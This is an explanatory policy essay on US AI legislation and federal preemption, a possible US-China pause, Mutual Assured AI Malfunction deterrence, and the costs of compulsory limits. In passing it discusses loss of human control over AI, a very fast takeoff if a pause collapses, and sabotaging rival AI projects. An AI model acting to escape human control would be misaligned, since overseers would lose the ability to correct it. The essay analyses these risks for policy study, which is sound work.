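The United States still has no comprehensive federal AI law (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). President Trump has tried to restrain the states instead. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech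 Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). None of the administration's attempts to override state laws is a statute, and the privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor a federal agency can cancel state laws without one (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026).

The main bill in the House of Representatives, the FRONTIER Act by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 calculations. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), an early draft would have blocked state laws for three years, and a safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The version introduced in July would bar states from imposing new requirements on developers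 for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting.

In November Trahan announced a change that would let stricter state laws survive, though the new text is not yet public. The change matters because a weak federal law that replaced all state laws would limit what anyone in America could demand of an unwilling leader. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, objects even to a temporary block on state laws. He told the panel that Keith covered, "Three years is a lifetime in AI."

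Stricter proposals with support in both parties range from compulsory kill switches to a ban on superintelligence, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Such a ban would limit how far companies could develop AI, which would in effect limit the speed of a leader already close to superintelligence.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and in one exit poll 56% of voters said AI and data centers were a major factor in their vote. But the president can veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House if everyone votes. Lau and colleagues count 56 Democratic senators and at least 259 Democratic representatives, so a limit on speed would need either Trump's signature or many Republican votes.

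### A leader in another country

American law would do little to restrain a leading developer in China, and a government that backs its own developer is unlikely to punish it for winning. China would face the same problem if the indifferent leader were American.

The AI Futures Project thinks the United States should slow its own companies without waiting for China. It estimates that China is four to eight months behind but would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped, because Chinese companies learn a lot from American models and research. Slower American progress would leave them less to copy or steal. China might also follow the example, and if it did not, the United States could speed up again. Slowing down alone would gain about a year, whereas an agreement between the two countries could gain many years.

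*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two rival countries. Each can join or stay out, pay to monitor the other, and break away in secret. The pause can last if the monitoring needed to deter a secret breakaway costs no more than either country gains by cooperating. In one example, the pause can be sustained for the first 18.9 months.

A pause gets harder to keep as the countries acquire more chips. Suppose a secret project to build AI more capable than the pause allows would take eight months with a tenth of a country's present chips. If the country's stock of chips doubles every six months, then after a year and a half, a tenth of it could do the same work in about one month, leaving the other country much less time to notice and respond. The AI Futures Project warns that unused chips could allow a very fast takeoff if the agreement collapsed. It proposes adding some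 means of destroying computing power on both sides if that happens.

Gan's condition also requires both countries to gain from the pause. A government that saw no danger in losing control of AI, or did not mind losing it, might still join to save money or protect a lead, but it would otherwise have no reason to sign.

American and Chinese leaders have accepted the principle of human control in one narrow area. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but neither country gave up any AI development by doing so.

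Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang suggest deterrence where an agreement is out of reach. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they argue that a country racing for dominance in AI should expect its rivals to sabotage its project. The rivals could start with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil training runs, and in the extreme case bomb data centers. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. To make the deterrence more stable, they recommend that countries agree on the steps of escalation and build data centers far from cities.

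The threat of sabotage could deter even a leader that is indifferent to human control, because it depends only on the leader wanting to finish the project. Suppose that in the payoff example, successful sabotage leaves the leader with nothing. The risk-taker would then prefer mutual restraint if it expected sabotage to succeed more than 25% of the time. The threshold would be 32% for the succession supporter, 33% for the doubter and 50% for the power-seeker.

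Critics, including researchers at the RAND Corporation, doubt that the comparison with nuclear weapons holds. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but a bid for dominance in AI looks much like ordinary AI development, and rivals may not agree on where the line is. A country could also hide its work or spread it over many sites, and cyberattacks might delay a project by only weeks. A leader that expects this would not be deterred by the threat of sabotage. Bombing would be more effective but could start a war between nuclear powers. The threat of sabotage might even speed up the race, if a country rushes to finish before its rivals are ready.

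### The case against compulsion

A slowdown delays the benefits of AI along with the dangers. One rule in Gan's comparison of ceilings puts a full year of computing power into safety first. Under that rule, customers receive nothing until the takeoff period ends after 30 months, and they lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years. A milder version reduces the loss to 4% but leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe instead of 2%. These figures measure services by quality and quantity, so they barely account for a patient who dies a year before AI finds a cure. Someone who puts the danger at 1% instead of 75% may reasonably think such a delay does more harm than good.

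A rule can also increase the danger. Gan finds that if safety research produced no useful knowledge, the compute minimums would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5 percentage points and the rule on older models would raise it by 17, because dangerous models would be in use for longer. This risk is greatest with a company that only pretends to do safety research.

Compulsion may protect companies that are already large. Matt Schruers, who heads the technology trade group CCIA, told the panel that inconsistent state rules burden small businesses most. His members include large companies with their own interest in lighter rules. A high threshold like the one in the FRONTIER Act spares most small developers, but not a newcomer about to challenge the leaders. Compute minimums set as percentages could hold back such a newcomer in particular, because 5% of a small company's chips may be too little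 to train a competitive model. A huge subsidy for one company makes the race safest in the model by Jensen and colleagues, but it would nearly create a monopoly.

The most serious objection to compulsory limits is that a government that decides who may train powerful AI could favor its friends, punish its critics or keep the best systems for its own use. If the power-seeker is a president or party leader, that person may want compulsory limits on everyone else.

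The AI Futures Project recognizes that its preferred rule, a risk ceiling, is the most open to this kind of abuse. The ceiling depends on assessors' opinions, and a company they treated unfairly could hardly prove it. A limit on computing power applies equally to every frontier company, and chip records could expose officials who ignored a violation.
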